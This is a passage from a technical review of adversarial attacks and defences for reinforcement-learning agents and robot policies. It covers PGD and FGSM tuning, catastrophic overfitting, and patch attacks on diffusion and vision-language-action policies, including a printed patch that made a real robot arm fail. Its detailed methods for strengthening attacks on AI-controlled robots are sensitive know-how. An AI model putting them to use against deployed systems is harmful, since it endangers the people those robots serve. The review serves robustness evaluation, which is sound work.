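| One random start | 25.8 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Multi | 11.9 | 0.2 | 21.5 |
| Multi-T | 12.1 | 0.3 | 21.3 |

At 15/255, Multi stopped nearly every crossing of the road and left the agent with 0.2 points. At 20/255 it left the agent with 21.5 points, and the lowest reward among the four attacks was 13.0. An attacker with a budget of 20/255 could have run Multi at 15/255 instead, so the reported robustness at 20/255 is too high by at least 12 points, apart from random variation between episodes.

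The corner problem is a likely explanation. With α = 0.375, the one-step attacks put pixels at the limit of the budget, whatever its size. If the harmful perturbations lie near 15 grey levels, an attack at 20 levels overshoots them. A step smaller than 2ε would leave some pixels inside the box, but with thousands of pixels the result might still miss a narrow harmful region. Also running the attack at several smaller budgets would be a more direct remedy.

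The score of 21.5 may also reflect the game itself. Scores between 21 and 22 recur under one-step attacks on quite different Freeway agents, including RADIAL at all three budgets and SA-DQN. An agent that keeps moving forward whatever it sees, and sometimes gets hit, could score this consistently. The attack may have changed the agent's behaviour thoroughly but left it with a simple strategy that earns more than half of the normal reward.

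### A check that needs no gradients

Interval bounds can also show how much an attack might have missed. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a score called greedy worst-case reward. On each frame, the calculation removes every action whose Q-value has an upper bound below the highest lower bound of any action, because no perturbation within the budget could make the agent choose it. The agent then has to take the remaining action with the lowest clean Q-value.

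Like Multi-T, the greedy score selects the action with the lowest Q-value. Multi-T considers only the actions that its 1,000 starts reached, so it can miss a dangerous one, whereas the greedy score considers every action that the bounds fail to exclude, which may include actions that no perturbation can cause. Zero gradients do not affect the greedy score because it never uses the attack's gradient.

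If both methods leave the agent with similar rewards, its resistance to this kind of frame-by-frame attack is fairly well established. A large gap could mean that the attack is weak or that the bounds are loose. Loose bounds are a serious possibility at the budgets where BCL agents show obfuscated gradients, because the intervals grow with both the budget and the depth of the network. The greedy score also only approximates the worst possible episode, because picking the lowest Q-value on each frame may not produce the lowest total reward. The number of runs needed to check every possible sequence of actions grows exponentially with the length of the game.

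## Procgen agents that resist one step but not PGD

Wu and Vorobeychik also tried their curriculum on FruitBot and Jumper, two games from the Procgen benchmark. Procgen generates levels automatically, so researchers can test agents on levels the agents have never played. In FruitBot, a robot steers through gaps in walls, gaining points for fruit and losing points for other objects. In Jumper, the agent searches a level for a single goal. The one-step attack failed on both games while the agents were still in training.

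The agents trained with PPO for 25 million steps on Procgen's easy setting. Wu and Vorobeychik then tested each one under 30-step PGD for 1,000 episodes on levels like those in training and on the full distribution of levels. They left out a third game, CoinRun, because repeating a single action in that game earns about as much as a RADIAL agent does at any attack budget.

### Rewards by budget

Some agents trained on frames attacked at a single budget. Others followed the BCL curriculum, starting from an undefended PPO agent or from a RADIAL agent. The curriculum raised the budget towards 20/255 on FruitBot and 40/255 on Jumper. It skipped budgets at which the agent already scored high enough under PGD (25 points on FruitBot, 6 on Jumper).

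In both tables, the first number in each cell is the average reward on training levels and the second is the average on the full distribution. For agents that Wu and Vorobeychik trained themselves, the tables give the median of three runs.

| FruitBot agent | No attack | PGD, 10/255 | PGD, 15/255 | PGD, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 30.2 / 26.1 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 0.7 / 0.1 | −0.7 / −0.5 |
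| RADIAL | 28.0 / 26.1 | −0.9 / −1.2 | −1.3 / −1.5 | −1.6 / −1.8 |
| Attacked frames at 20/255 only | 31.1 / 28.3 | 28.7 / 26.5 | 26.4 / 24.6 | 24.4 / 20.4 |
| BCL from undefended | 32.1 / 28.8 | 30.0 / 27.6 | 27.4 / 25.5 | 24.2 / 21.6 |
| BCL from RADIAL | 31.4 / 27.0 | 30.8 / 26.3 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 20.2 / 17.9 |

| Jumper agent | No attack | PGD, 10/255 | PGD, 20/255 | PGD, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
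| Undefended | 8.69 / 4.22 | 3.42 / 2.81 | 3.61 / 2.62 | 2.94 / 2.50 |
| RADIAL | 6.59 / 3.85 | 5.43 / 3.03 | 2.45 / 2.04 | 1.44 / 1.44 |
| Attacked frames at 40/255 only | 7.57 / 4.55 | 4.98 / 3.81 | 4.35 / 3.35 | 3.52 / 2.51 |
| BCL from undefended | 8.67 / 4.57 | 8.15 / 4.64 | 8.40 / 4.65 | 7.84 / 4.41 |
| BCL from RADIAL | 8.09 / 4.39 | 8.29 / 4.29 | 8.40 / 4.09 | 6.93 / 3.85 |

The curriculum made a large difference on Jumper but little on FruitBot, where training on attacked frames at one budget worked almost as well. The standard errors for Jumper are consistent with a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 0 otherwise, so the BCL agent that started from an undefended agent finished about 78% of training levels under PGD at 40/255, compared with 35% for the agent trained only at that budget.

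The resistance carried over to new levels. The same kind of BCL agent on FruitBot kept 75% of its clean reward at 20/255 on both sets of levels. On Jumper, the agents finished fewer than half of the levels from the full distribution even without an attack, so PGD could reduce their reward by less.

These results also narrow down what the ambiguous PGD step size of 0.1 could mean. On the Procgen code's pixel scale of 0 to 255, thirty steps of 0.1 would move a pixel by at most three grey levels, so PGD started from the clean image would produce the same image at every budget in the tables. The rewards fall as the budget grows, so the steps were probably longer, either a tenth of the budget or a tenth of the brightness range.

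### Where the one-step attack failed

For FruitBot, Wu and Vorobeychik generated the training frames with random-start FGSM. They stopped the curriculum when the agent passed 25 points under PGD at the target budget of 20/255. They also stopped it when PGD at the current budget still held the agent below the threshold, but random-start FGSM at the full 20/255 left the reward close to its clean level. In the second case, the one-step attack no longer produced useful training frames, and they report that more training would have made the agent less robust.

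Five of the six BCL agents for FruitBot finished below 25 points at 20/255, so they probably stopped under the second rule. PGD left these five with between 20.2 and 24.4 points on training levels, out of clean rewards of about 31 or 32, and the worst of them lost 36% of its reward. The one-step attack missed this damage, but the gap between the attacks is small compared with that for the RoadRunner agents that kept nearly all their reward under one step and lost nearly all of it under PGD.

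On Jumper, Wu and Vorobeychik found random-start FGSM "not effective" and trained on 10-step PGD instead. Each training run then took 34 hours on one graphics card, compared with 10 hours on FruitBot. If the two games otherwise take equally long, each extra gradient step added about 2.7 hours, and training on 30-step PGD would have taken about 87 hours a run. The Jumper curriculum skipped budgets, so each agent that started from an undefended one needed only four runs, or 136 hours. Training at every budget from 2/255 to 40/255 would have taken 39 runs, or about eight weeks.

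### How a classifier loses its resistance to PGD

An agent that resists one step but not PGD may have undergone catastrophic overfitting, a failure known from research on image classifiers. Wong and colleagues saw it as a sudden collapse of accuracy under PGD, even on the training images. They found that the step size, starting point, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs (passes through the training data) could all cause it. Their remedy resembles the FruitBot rule. They measured accuracy under PGD on a small batch during training and stopped when it collapsed. For training on plain FGSM, this kept robust accuracy at 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

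The term "catastrophic overfitting" can mislead because, as *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out, the network overfits to a weak attack, not to its training images. The paper also shows that a one-step attack other than FGSM can cause the same collapse.

Wong and colleagues thought that FGSM training fails because the network trains only on corners of the budget box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a network on 10-step PGD but moved every pixel in each finished perturbation to +ε or −ε, so the network saw only corners. It reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners therefore works if the attack picks damaging ones.

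They explain the benefit of a random start by the length of the perturbation. For a step size α up to 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

With α = 1.25ε, the perturbation has a typical size of 0.89ε, or about seven grey levels when the budget is eight. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the clean image, where the linear approximation behind FGSM is better. With early stopping, training on FGSM from the clean image with a step of seven levels gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with a full step of eight. This suggests that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation. It also only postpones the failure to larger budgets. Networks trained on plain FGSM stayed robust up to a budget of 6/255 and networks trained with a random start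 up to 9/255, but the latter scored 0% at 10/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the collapse to a loss that stops being nearly linear inside the budget box. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η in the box:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when both gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the gradient is constant throughout the box, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. When they trained a network on FGSM with a budget of 8/255, it collapsed around the 23rd epoch:

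| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

FGSM is a good attack early in training. A newly initialised network of this kind has an alignment of about 0.85, and before the collapse PGD raised the average loss at most 5% higher than FGSM did. Training on FGSM images therefore produces real resistance at first. But this training only lowers the loss at the single perturbation that FGSM produces for each image. The network can lower that loss by resisting every perturbation in the box, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points to a harmless corner. In the second case, the FGSM images become easy to classify, and training on them no longer penalises the network for harmful perturbations elsewhere in the box, which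 PGD can still find.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, which was small enough for them to find what had made its loss nonlinear. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. On a clean image, the filter's output was below the activation threshold almost everywhere, but a little random noise activated nearly half of the positions. Suppose all positions carry equal weight, and 1% are active on the clean image and 50% on the noisy one. The cosine between the gradients for the two images is then at most 0.01/√(0.01 × 0.5), or 0.14. Setting this filter to zero raised the measured gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

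The GradAlign defence adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower because the penalty itself contains gradients. Networks trained on two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets than those trained on FGSM. ImageNet classifiers did not collapse under FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the network trained with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while the one trained on plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10.

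### What later work has added

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that even before the collapse, a few attacked training images have a lower loss than their clean versions, so the attack helps the network on those images. Its remedy is to penalise changes in these abnormal examples. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had learned that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, with the training attack's perturbation as the trigger.

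Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks every few dozen batches, instead of once per epoch, as their robustness collapsed. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the 200 to 300 batches before that, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32. This decline gave some warning of the collapse, but measuring once per epoch would have missed it.

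Pan also shows why training does not reverse the damage. He kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust, and measured the training loss along the path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69 to 77% of its value, so minimizing the loss does little to move the weights back. Resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy fell by more than eight points prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs of an improved training method. Without the reset, half of that method's runs collapsed. Four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate, and the reset failed for training on plain FGSM, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

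Pan's most useful result for testing agents concerns short PGD runs. As accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed, accuracy under three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 rose to 86%. Starting from the clean image, three such steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. A tester who switched from FGSM to this version of PGD would have missed the collapse.

Researchers have proposed many remedies for the collapse, but its cause remains unsettled. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size during training. The collapse may be more common than final scores suggest, since *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes earlier work that found brief collapses between mini-batches even in successful runs.

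### Whether FruitBot and Jumper fit the explanation

The FruitBot results resemble those of the classifiers. As on Atari, Wu and Vorobeychik used a step large enough to cross the whole box, so random starts no longer shortened the perturbation, which is what helps random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10. The reward stayed close to its clean level under the one-step attack but not under PGD. They also report that further training reduced robustness, which fits because an agent whose training attack has stopped working is effectively training on clean frames.

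The severity does not fit as well. Three agents trained on FruitBot at 20/255 for all 25 million steps still earned between 21.0 and 26.0 points under PGD at that budget. They averaged 23.8, more than the 21.5 of agents trained at 10/255, so training on the one-step attack was still useful at twice the budget at which random-start training collapsed on CIFAR-10. Reward may hide part of a collapse, since an agent can choose many wrong actions without losing points. The early stop may also have ended the curriculum agents' training before the worst of the collapse. The published scores cannot show whether robustness fell suddenly or the one-step attack gradually became less useful.

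The loss is another possible cause. For PPO, the one-step attack minimises the average logit under the agent's own action probabilities, where a logit z_a is the score that the softmax turns into the probability p_a. PGD raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of the one-step objective is

$$\nabla \sum_a p_a z_a = \sum_a p_a\,(1+z_a-\bar z)\,\nabla z_a,\qquad \bar z=\sum_a p_a z_a.$$

The coefficients on the right add up to 1, so lowering every logit by one lowers the objective by one but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attack can therefore make progress on its objective without affecting the agent's behaviour. For cross-entropy, the coefficients add up to zero, so shifting all the logits equally doesn't change the loss. If the stopping rule used the same one-step objective as training, part of the FruitBot gap may come from the difference in loss rather than the number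 of steps.

On Jumper the cause is even less certain. Wu and Vorobeychik do not specify whether random-start FGSM failed against the original agent or only after some training. The original agent was vulnerable, since PGD at 10/255 cut its reward on training levels from 8.69 to 3.42. If one step already failed against that agent, catastrophic overfitting could not be the cause, because it develops during training on a one-step attack. The cause could instead be the overlong step, the objective or a loss that was curved from the outset. Switching to 10-step PGD changed both the number of steps and the loss, so its success does not identify the cause.

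Measuring gradient alignment throughout training could help decide between these explanations. A tester would save the agent's weights at short intervals and evaluate every copy on the same 1,000 frames, because the frames an agent encounters change with its behaviour. For each copy, they would record the alignment of the cross-entropy gradient, the cosine between the one-step and PGD perturbations, and the reward under both attacks with the same loss. With 30-step PGD, computing the alignment and the cosine takes about 32,000 gradients per copy, fewer than attacking one 1,250-frame Atari episode in the same way.

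With catastrophic overfitting, the alignment would start high and drop sharply as the gap between the two rewards opens. A low alignment before any adversarial training would mean the undefended agent's loss was already curved. If the alignment stayed high while the one-step attack failed, the tester could repeat that attack with the cross-entropy loss, and then with a step of 1.25ε, to find which setting caused the failure.

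## Step size and the strength of attacks on robot manipulation policies

Wu and Vorobeychik used the same step sizes against every Atari agent, so their scores cannot show how much step size mattered. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms by taking a published attack and changing only the size of its gradient-sign steps. The attack became far stronger, and a defence that had looked useful against the published version lost most of its effect.

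The target was a diffusion policy, a network trained on human demonstrations that produces arm movements by starting with random numbers and removing the noise over several passes. It takes two camera views of 84 × 84 pixels as input. The arm has to move a can into a bin in the can task and fit a square nut over a peg in the square task. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so Jiang measured an attack's strength by the policy's success rate under that attack.

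### Patches and whole-image perturbations

Chen, Xue and Chen published the attack, called DP-Attacker, in 2024. Jiang tested the version that puts a patch in the robot's view, like a printed sticker. A patch may change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it cannot touch the rest of the image. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the patched image as

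$$v' = (1-m)\odot v + m\odot\delta,$$

where v is the clean image, δ is the patch, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The gradient-sign update works as before, except that the projection clips each patch pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1, not to within ε of its clean value.

A small patch can change the loss as much as a faint perturbation of the whole image. Xu and colleagues use patches of 50 × 50 pixels on images of 224 × 224, covering 5% of the area. Turning a pixel black or white changes it by 0.5 on average if clean values are spread evenly. If the covered pixels have average weight in a linear loss, the patch therefore changes the loss about as much as a whole-image perturbation with ε = 0.025, or six grey levels.

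The same patch also has to work on every frame, whatever the camera's angle and distance. The attacker optimizes it in advance on many recorded images, with a new batch at each step, and needs no gradients while the robot is running. A per-frame attack such as PGD solves an easier problem, one image at a time, but must compute its gradients during the episode.

### Retuning DP-Attacker

Jiang trained each new patch for 11 passes through the data, with the same batch size and random seed, and tested it in 200 episodes. The table gives the undefended policy's success rate and includes the two intermediate step sizes only for the can task.

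| Patch | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Released with DP-Attacker, raw gradient | 0.175 | 0.680 |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.0001 | 0.185 | 0.700 |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.0005 | 0.030 | – |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.0015 | 0.030 | – |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Using the gradient's sign with a step size of 0.0001, as stated in the DP-Attacker paper, produced a patch about as strong as the released one, which was made with raw gradients. Raising the step size made the attack stronger. On the can task, a fivefold increase cut the policy's success rate from 0.185 to 0.030, and a further tenfold increase cut it only to 0.025.

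The likely reason is that step size limits how much a patch pixel can change. With a step size of 0.0001, a pixel needs 10,000 updates to go from black to white, compared with 2,000 at 0.0005 and 200 at 0.005. If 11 passes contain only a few thousand updates, the published step size leaves many pixels near their starting values.

Jiang concludes that the attack on the can task stops improving at a step size of about 0.0005. The success rates don't quite establish this, because they are already so close to zero (0.030 and 0.025, or six and five successes in 200 episodes) that a stronger attack could hardly lower them further. The square task leaves more room for improvement, but results at only two step sizes cannot show where the improvement ends.

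Using a single random seed is another weakness. Running 200 episodes shows how much the outcome varies for a given patch, but not how much patches vary between training runs, which can be a lot. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked a diffusion policy on a simpler task, lifting a cube. It succeeded 47% of the time, with a standard deviation of 34 points across three seeds. Chance differences between sets of 50 episodes would produce a standard deviation of only about seven points. Jiang's result is still more secure than a single comparison would be, because all three larger step sizes gave much stronger patches on the can task, and the largest also did so on the square task.

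### What the stronger patches did to a defence

Jiang used the patches to test encoder fine-tuning, a defence adapted from Xu and colleagues. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the rest of the policy uses to compute actions. Jiang trained only the encoder, for 3,000 steps, on images with the published patch at random positions. An extra term in the loss trained it to produce similar embeddings for the patched and clean images by moving the patched image's embedding towards the clean one's.

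The measure of the defence is the share of the lost success that it restores:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{success with defence} - \text{success without}}{\text{clean success} - \text{success without}}$$

| Patch | Can: success with defence | Can: share recovered | Square: success with defence | Square: share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released with DP-Attacker | 0.535 | 44.4% | 0.835 | 59.6% |
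| Gradient sign, α = 0.0001 | 0.540 | 44.4% | 0.805 | 43.8% |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.0005 | 0.125 | 9.9% | – | – |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.0015 | 0.100 | 7.3% | – | – |
| Gradient sign, α = 0.005 | 0.095 | 7.3% | 0.595 | 25.8% |

On the can task, the defence raised the success rate by 0.355 against the sign patch with the published step size but by only 0.07 against the strongest patch. If it had been tested against the published attack alone, it would have looked like a useful defence that lowered clean success by 1.5 points.

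The percentages make the evidence from the square task look stronger than it is. The defence added 0.105 to the success rate at the smallest step size and 0.120 at the largest, so its absolute benefit was about the same against both patches. It recovered a smaller share of the lost success against the stronger patch because that patch did more damage.

The defence got worse when Jiang trained it more thoroughly, generating a new patch against the current encoder at every training step. On the can task, the share recovered was 15.6% against the published patch and 3.6% against the strongest one. This version is closer to the original recipe, in which Xu and colleagues keep updating the patch during fine-tuning and restart it from random pixels every 1,000 iterations.

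### Why a smaller gradient did not stop the attack

Jiang compared the gradients of the original and fine-tuned encoders on the same images with the same patch. Fine-tuning had shrunk the gradient to 11% and 21% of its former size on the two tasks. The patch's effect on the embedding had shrunk almost as much, to 15% and 28%, so the encoder had really become less sensitive, as the training intended.

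A gradient-sign attack takes steps of the same length anyway. For any positive number c,

$$\mathrm{sign}(c\,g) = \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Suppose a defence reduces a pixel's gradient from 2 to 0.2. A raw-gradient step with a multiplier of 0.01 shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, while a sign step of 0.005 stays the same size. The defence therefore slows only the raw-gradient attack, and the attacker can undo this by raising the multiplier to 0.1.

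This explains why the attacker can still move the pixels, but not why moving them still does damage. Each full-length step now changes the embedding less. If the response is roughly linear and has fallen to 15% of its former size, the attacker must move the pixels nearly seven times as far for the same effect. A patch may have room for this, because its pixels can range from black to white and very small steps may have used little of that range. Under a per-pixel budget, a perturbation that had reached its limit could not grow further, so lower sensitivity could give more lasting protection.

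Jiang's explanation also assumes that the attacker computed the stronger patches on the fine-tuned encoder, which the paper does not state explicitly. If Jiang computed them on the original encoder, that encoder's gradients never shrank, and sign steps cannot explain the result. The experiment would then show that fine-tuning on a weak patch gives little protection against stronger ones. The practical lesson about tuning the attack would be the same.

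Jiang argues that the defence did not work by obfuscating gradients, that is, by making them zero or misleading. The old and new gradients had a cosine of 0.64 on one task and 0.71 on the other, whereas two random directions in a space of thousands of pixels would have a cosine near zero. The smaller gradient also correctly reflected a smaller response. PGD failed to do damage on Wu and Vorobeychik's agents with obfuscated gradients, although other attacks succeeded. In contrast, an ordinary gradient attack broke this defence once it took longer steps.

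### How to recognise a plateau in noisy rollouts

Jiang also ran PGD on individual camera images, with a budget of ε = 0.03 at every pixel. This is between seven and eight grey levels, and the step size of ε/16 is about half a level. The policy looks at the cameras at every second control step and plans several movements ahead. The attacker perturbed two consecutive looks out of every seven and left the others clean. On the can task, where the policy always succeeded without an attack, the results were:

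| PGD steps per attacked image | Total movement available to a pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1ε | 0.78 |
| 200 | 12.5ε | 0.56 |
| 500 | 31ε | 0.64 |

Fifty steps could already move a pixel across the full 2ε width of the box, so the further drop at 200 steps probably comes from correcting earlier moves. Jiang concluded that the attack had stopped improving by 200 steps and used that number in the main experiments.

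The rise in the policy's success rate from 0.56 at 200 steps to 0.64 at 500 steps could be due to chance. The published win counts imply 50 episodes per setting, so the rates are 28 and 32 successes, and the difference between them has a standard error of about ten percentage points. When Jiang repeated one test of this size with the same starting positions, the success rate also changed by 0.08. A 500-step attack need not be weaker than a 200-step attack, because it includes the first 200 steps and the attacker can keep the best image found.

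The evidence for the first drop is better but still modest. The fall from 0.78 to 0.56 is 2.4 standard errors, and the difference between 50 and 500 steps is only 1.6. If the true difference between 200 and 500 steps were eight points, a tester would need nearly 600 episodes at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting it. Starting both attacks from the same positions and comparing them episode by episode would reduce that number. Tracking the attack's loss on a fixed set of images also helps, because the loss changes more smoothly than a count of successes and failures.

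If adding steps stops making a PGD attack stronger, that result holds only for the step size used. Doldo and colleagues found on image classifiers that PGD with a fixed step size α can cycle between the same points. More steps then don't help, but a different α might. Jiang varied the step size for the patch attack and the number of steps for the per-frame attack, but did not vary both together.

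The right number of steps also depends on the policy. Jiang tested the same attack on an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), another network that learns from demonstrations and plans several movements ahead. ACT succeeded 85% of the time without an attack but never when attacked with 200 steps, so that test could not show which defences worked better. Its success rate was 1.0% with 20 steps and 80.5% with five. Starting from the clean image, five steps of ε/16 can use at most 5/16 of the budget, so the five-step test was effectively an attack with ε = 0.009.

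### A defence that held against more steps

Jiang's main proposal is a defence that changes how the policy's overlapping plans are combined, without trying to make the policy less sensitive. The policy replans before it has finished its previous plan, so seven or eight plans contain a movement for the same moment. Jiang takes the median of each coordinate of these movements, instead of their weighted average as in the usual method, temporal ensembling.

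Suppose five clean plans move the gripper by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 centimetres, and two attacked plans each move it by 30. The average is 9.4 centimetres and the median is 1.3. Raising the attacked values to 300 increases the average to 87 and leaves the median unchanged. As long as fewer than half of the plans come from attacked images, the median stays within the range of the clean plans, however large the errors in the attacked plans are.

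Under the attack with 50, 200 and 500 steps, the median recovered 82%, 75% and 78% of the lost success. The fine-tuned encoder recovered 9%, 13% and −11%, none of them distinguishable from zero. Its training on patches did not carry over to faint changes across the whole image.

The attacker in this comparison maximised the policy's loss but ignored the median, which could have made the defence look better than it is. Jiang therefore also tested an idealised attacker who could set the affected plans to any values, as long as fewer than half were affected. The policy's success rate fell no lower than 0.88 on the can task and 0.65 on the square task.

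The median gave no protection against DP-Attacker's released patch. With the patch in view, the policy succeeded 19% of the time with either method. Every plan comes from an image that contains the patch, so all the plans shift in much the same way, and so does their median.

All of these results come from simulation, in a single-author paper. Jiang inserted the patch into the rendered images and did not test printed patches, changes in lighting or a physical robot. Jiang also tested only one defence of each type, so the failure of this fine-tuning recipe does not show that every attempt to reduce sensitivity would fail.

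### Step rules in other attacks on robots

Jiang's finding raises the question of how well other attacks on robots have been tuned. Five other papers from 2025 and 2026 attack image-based robot policies in different ways, but none varies the step size or compares FGSM with PGD on the same policy. Five papers are too few to show how common this omission is.

Kalra and colleagues studied behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. They computed one fixed perturbation for all frames, with a budget of 16/256. The attack sums the gradients over the whole set of demonstrations, takes one step along the sign of the sum, and repeats. With a single pass and α = ε, the attack would be a form of FGSM, so they could have compared one step with many by changing only those two settings, but they varied the budget instead.

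On the can task, the diffusion policy's success rate fell from 0.97 to zero under attack. Under random noise of the same budget, it was 0.99. The other algorithms that could do the task fell to 0.05 or below. On the cube-lifting task, implicit behaviour cloning (IBC), which searches for the action that its network scores best, fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to randomness in how IBC selects actions. Another possible cause is a poorly tuned attack, because the perturbation maximises IBC's training loss on randomly sampled actions, which may differ from the ones its search considers.

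Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, painted a misleading texture on a three-dimensional object, such as a mustard bottle, to draw a robot with a wrist camera towards it. They divided the gradient by its Euclidean length and took 10,000 steps of length 0.1. Like taking the sign, this discards the gradient's overall size, but pixels with larger gradients still move further. Each step's length is spread over the whole texture, so if the texture had a million values, a typical value would move by only 0.0001 per step, the same as in DP-Attacker. Over 10,000 steps, it could still go from black to white.

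Other attacks use the raw gradient. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) optimize a 42 × 42 pixel patch with a multiplier that starts at 20 and falls by 5% at each of 50 steps. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) also write their per-frame PGD attack with the raw gradient. For a second attack, a fixed perturbation, they use Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

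| Attack | What it changes | Update | If the gradient shrinks tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Patch, or selected frames | Gradient sign | Same step length |
| Kalra and colleagues | Every frame, same perturbation | Sign of the summed gradient | Same step length |
| Lee and colleagues | Texture of an object | Gradient divided by its length | Same step length |
| Jin and colleagues, fixed | Every frame, same perturbation | Adam | Almost the same step length |
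| Jin and colleagues, PGD | Every frame, new perturbation | Raw gradient | Steps ten times shorter |
| Wang and colleagues | Patch | Raw gradient | Steps ten times shorter |

The last column matters most for testing defences. If the gradient stays constant, the 50 steps used by Wang and colleagues move a pixel by 369 times that gradient in total. A defence that shrank the gradient to a tenth would shrink this distance equally, and would look effective until the attacker raised the multiplier. An evaluator who uses raw gradients therefore has to retune the step size for each defended policy. If the attack uses only the gradient's sign, the same step size moves the pixels equally far on every policy, though a different step size may work better.

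### One patch attack with different amounts of optimization

The attacks by Xu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both target vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Both teams tested OpenVLA, an openly available model of this kind, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups. They compared their attacks with UADA, an earlier patch attack designed for OpenVLA.

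UADA was much more effective in the tests by Xu and colleagues than in those by Wang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found that it made OpenVLA fail 97% of the time, averaged over the four groups. Wang and colleagues limited every attack to 50 steps and to the first frames of an episode. With 40 frames, UADA made OpenVLA fail 56% of the time, while their own attack caused failure in 81% of episodes under the same limits.

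The number of steps cannot fully explain the result, because the patches also differed in size and Wang and colleagues set out to study attacks restricted to early frames. But 56% is not far above the 47% that Xu and colleagues measured with a patch of random noise and no attack. Giving every attack the same number of steps is fair in one sense, yet it can favour an attack whose settings suit that number. A fairer comparison would tune each attack's step size within the limit.

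Xu and colleagues ran their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) for up to 50,000 iterations with a step size of 2/255. EDPA maximises the change in the image embedding and disturbs the embedding's match with the instruction. Its steps are larger than any Jiang tried, and 128 of them can take a pixel from black to white, so EDPA is unlikely to share DP-Attacker's problem. OpenVLA failed every task under EDPA and 25% of tasks without an attack.

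Encoder fine-tuning then reduced OpenVLA's failure rate under EDPA to 66%. By Jiang's measure, this recovers 46% of the lost success, close to the 44% that the adapted defence recovered on the can task against the published patch. But the fine-tuned model still failed 78% of the time under UADA. EDPA had been slightly stronger than UADA against the original model, but was clearly weaker against the fine-tuned one, which had been trained against EDPA patches. Testing with EDPA alone would have overstated the benefit of the defence.

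Xu and colleagues found that larger EDPA patches caused more failures on all three models they tested. Wang and colleagues found that 30 early frames worked about as well as 40. They also printed an 18-centimetre-square patch and placed it in front of a real robot arm. Over 50 trials per task, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, so an attack can make a real robot fail most of the time without any search for the best step size.

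### Many steps on every camera frame

Jin and colleagues tested per-frame PGD on a physical robot, a research version of the da Vinci surgical system. The robot either removed pieces of foam from soft artificial tissue, to simulate cleaning a wound, or passed a needle through the tissue. The researchers attacked ACT, Diffusion Policy and the vision-language-action model π₀. Each test had ten trials.

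PGD reduced every policy to zero successes on both tasks when its goal was only to disrupt. The fixed perturbation left between zero and six successes in ten, and random noise had little effect. A third attack, which trains a separate network to produce a perturbation in one pass, also left no successes. Zero in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so these results can't show whether PGD or the third attack is stronger. The trained network also had no strict limit on how much it could change each pixel, and it usually altered the images more.

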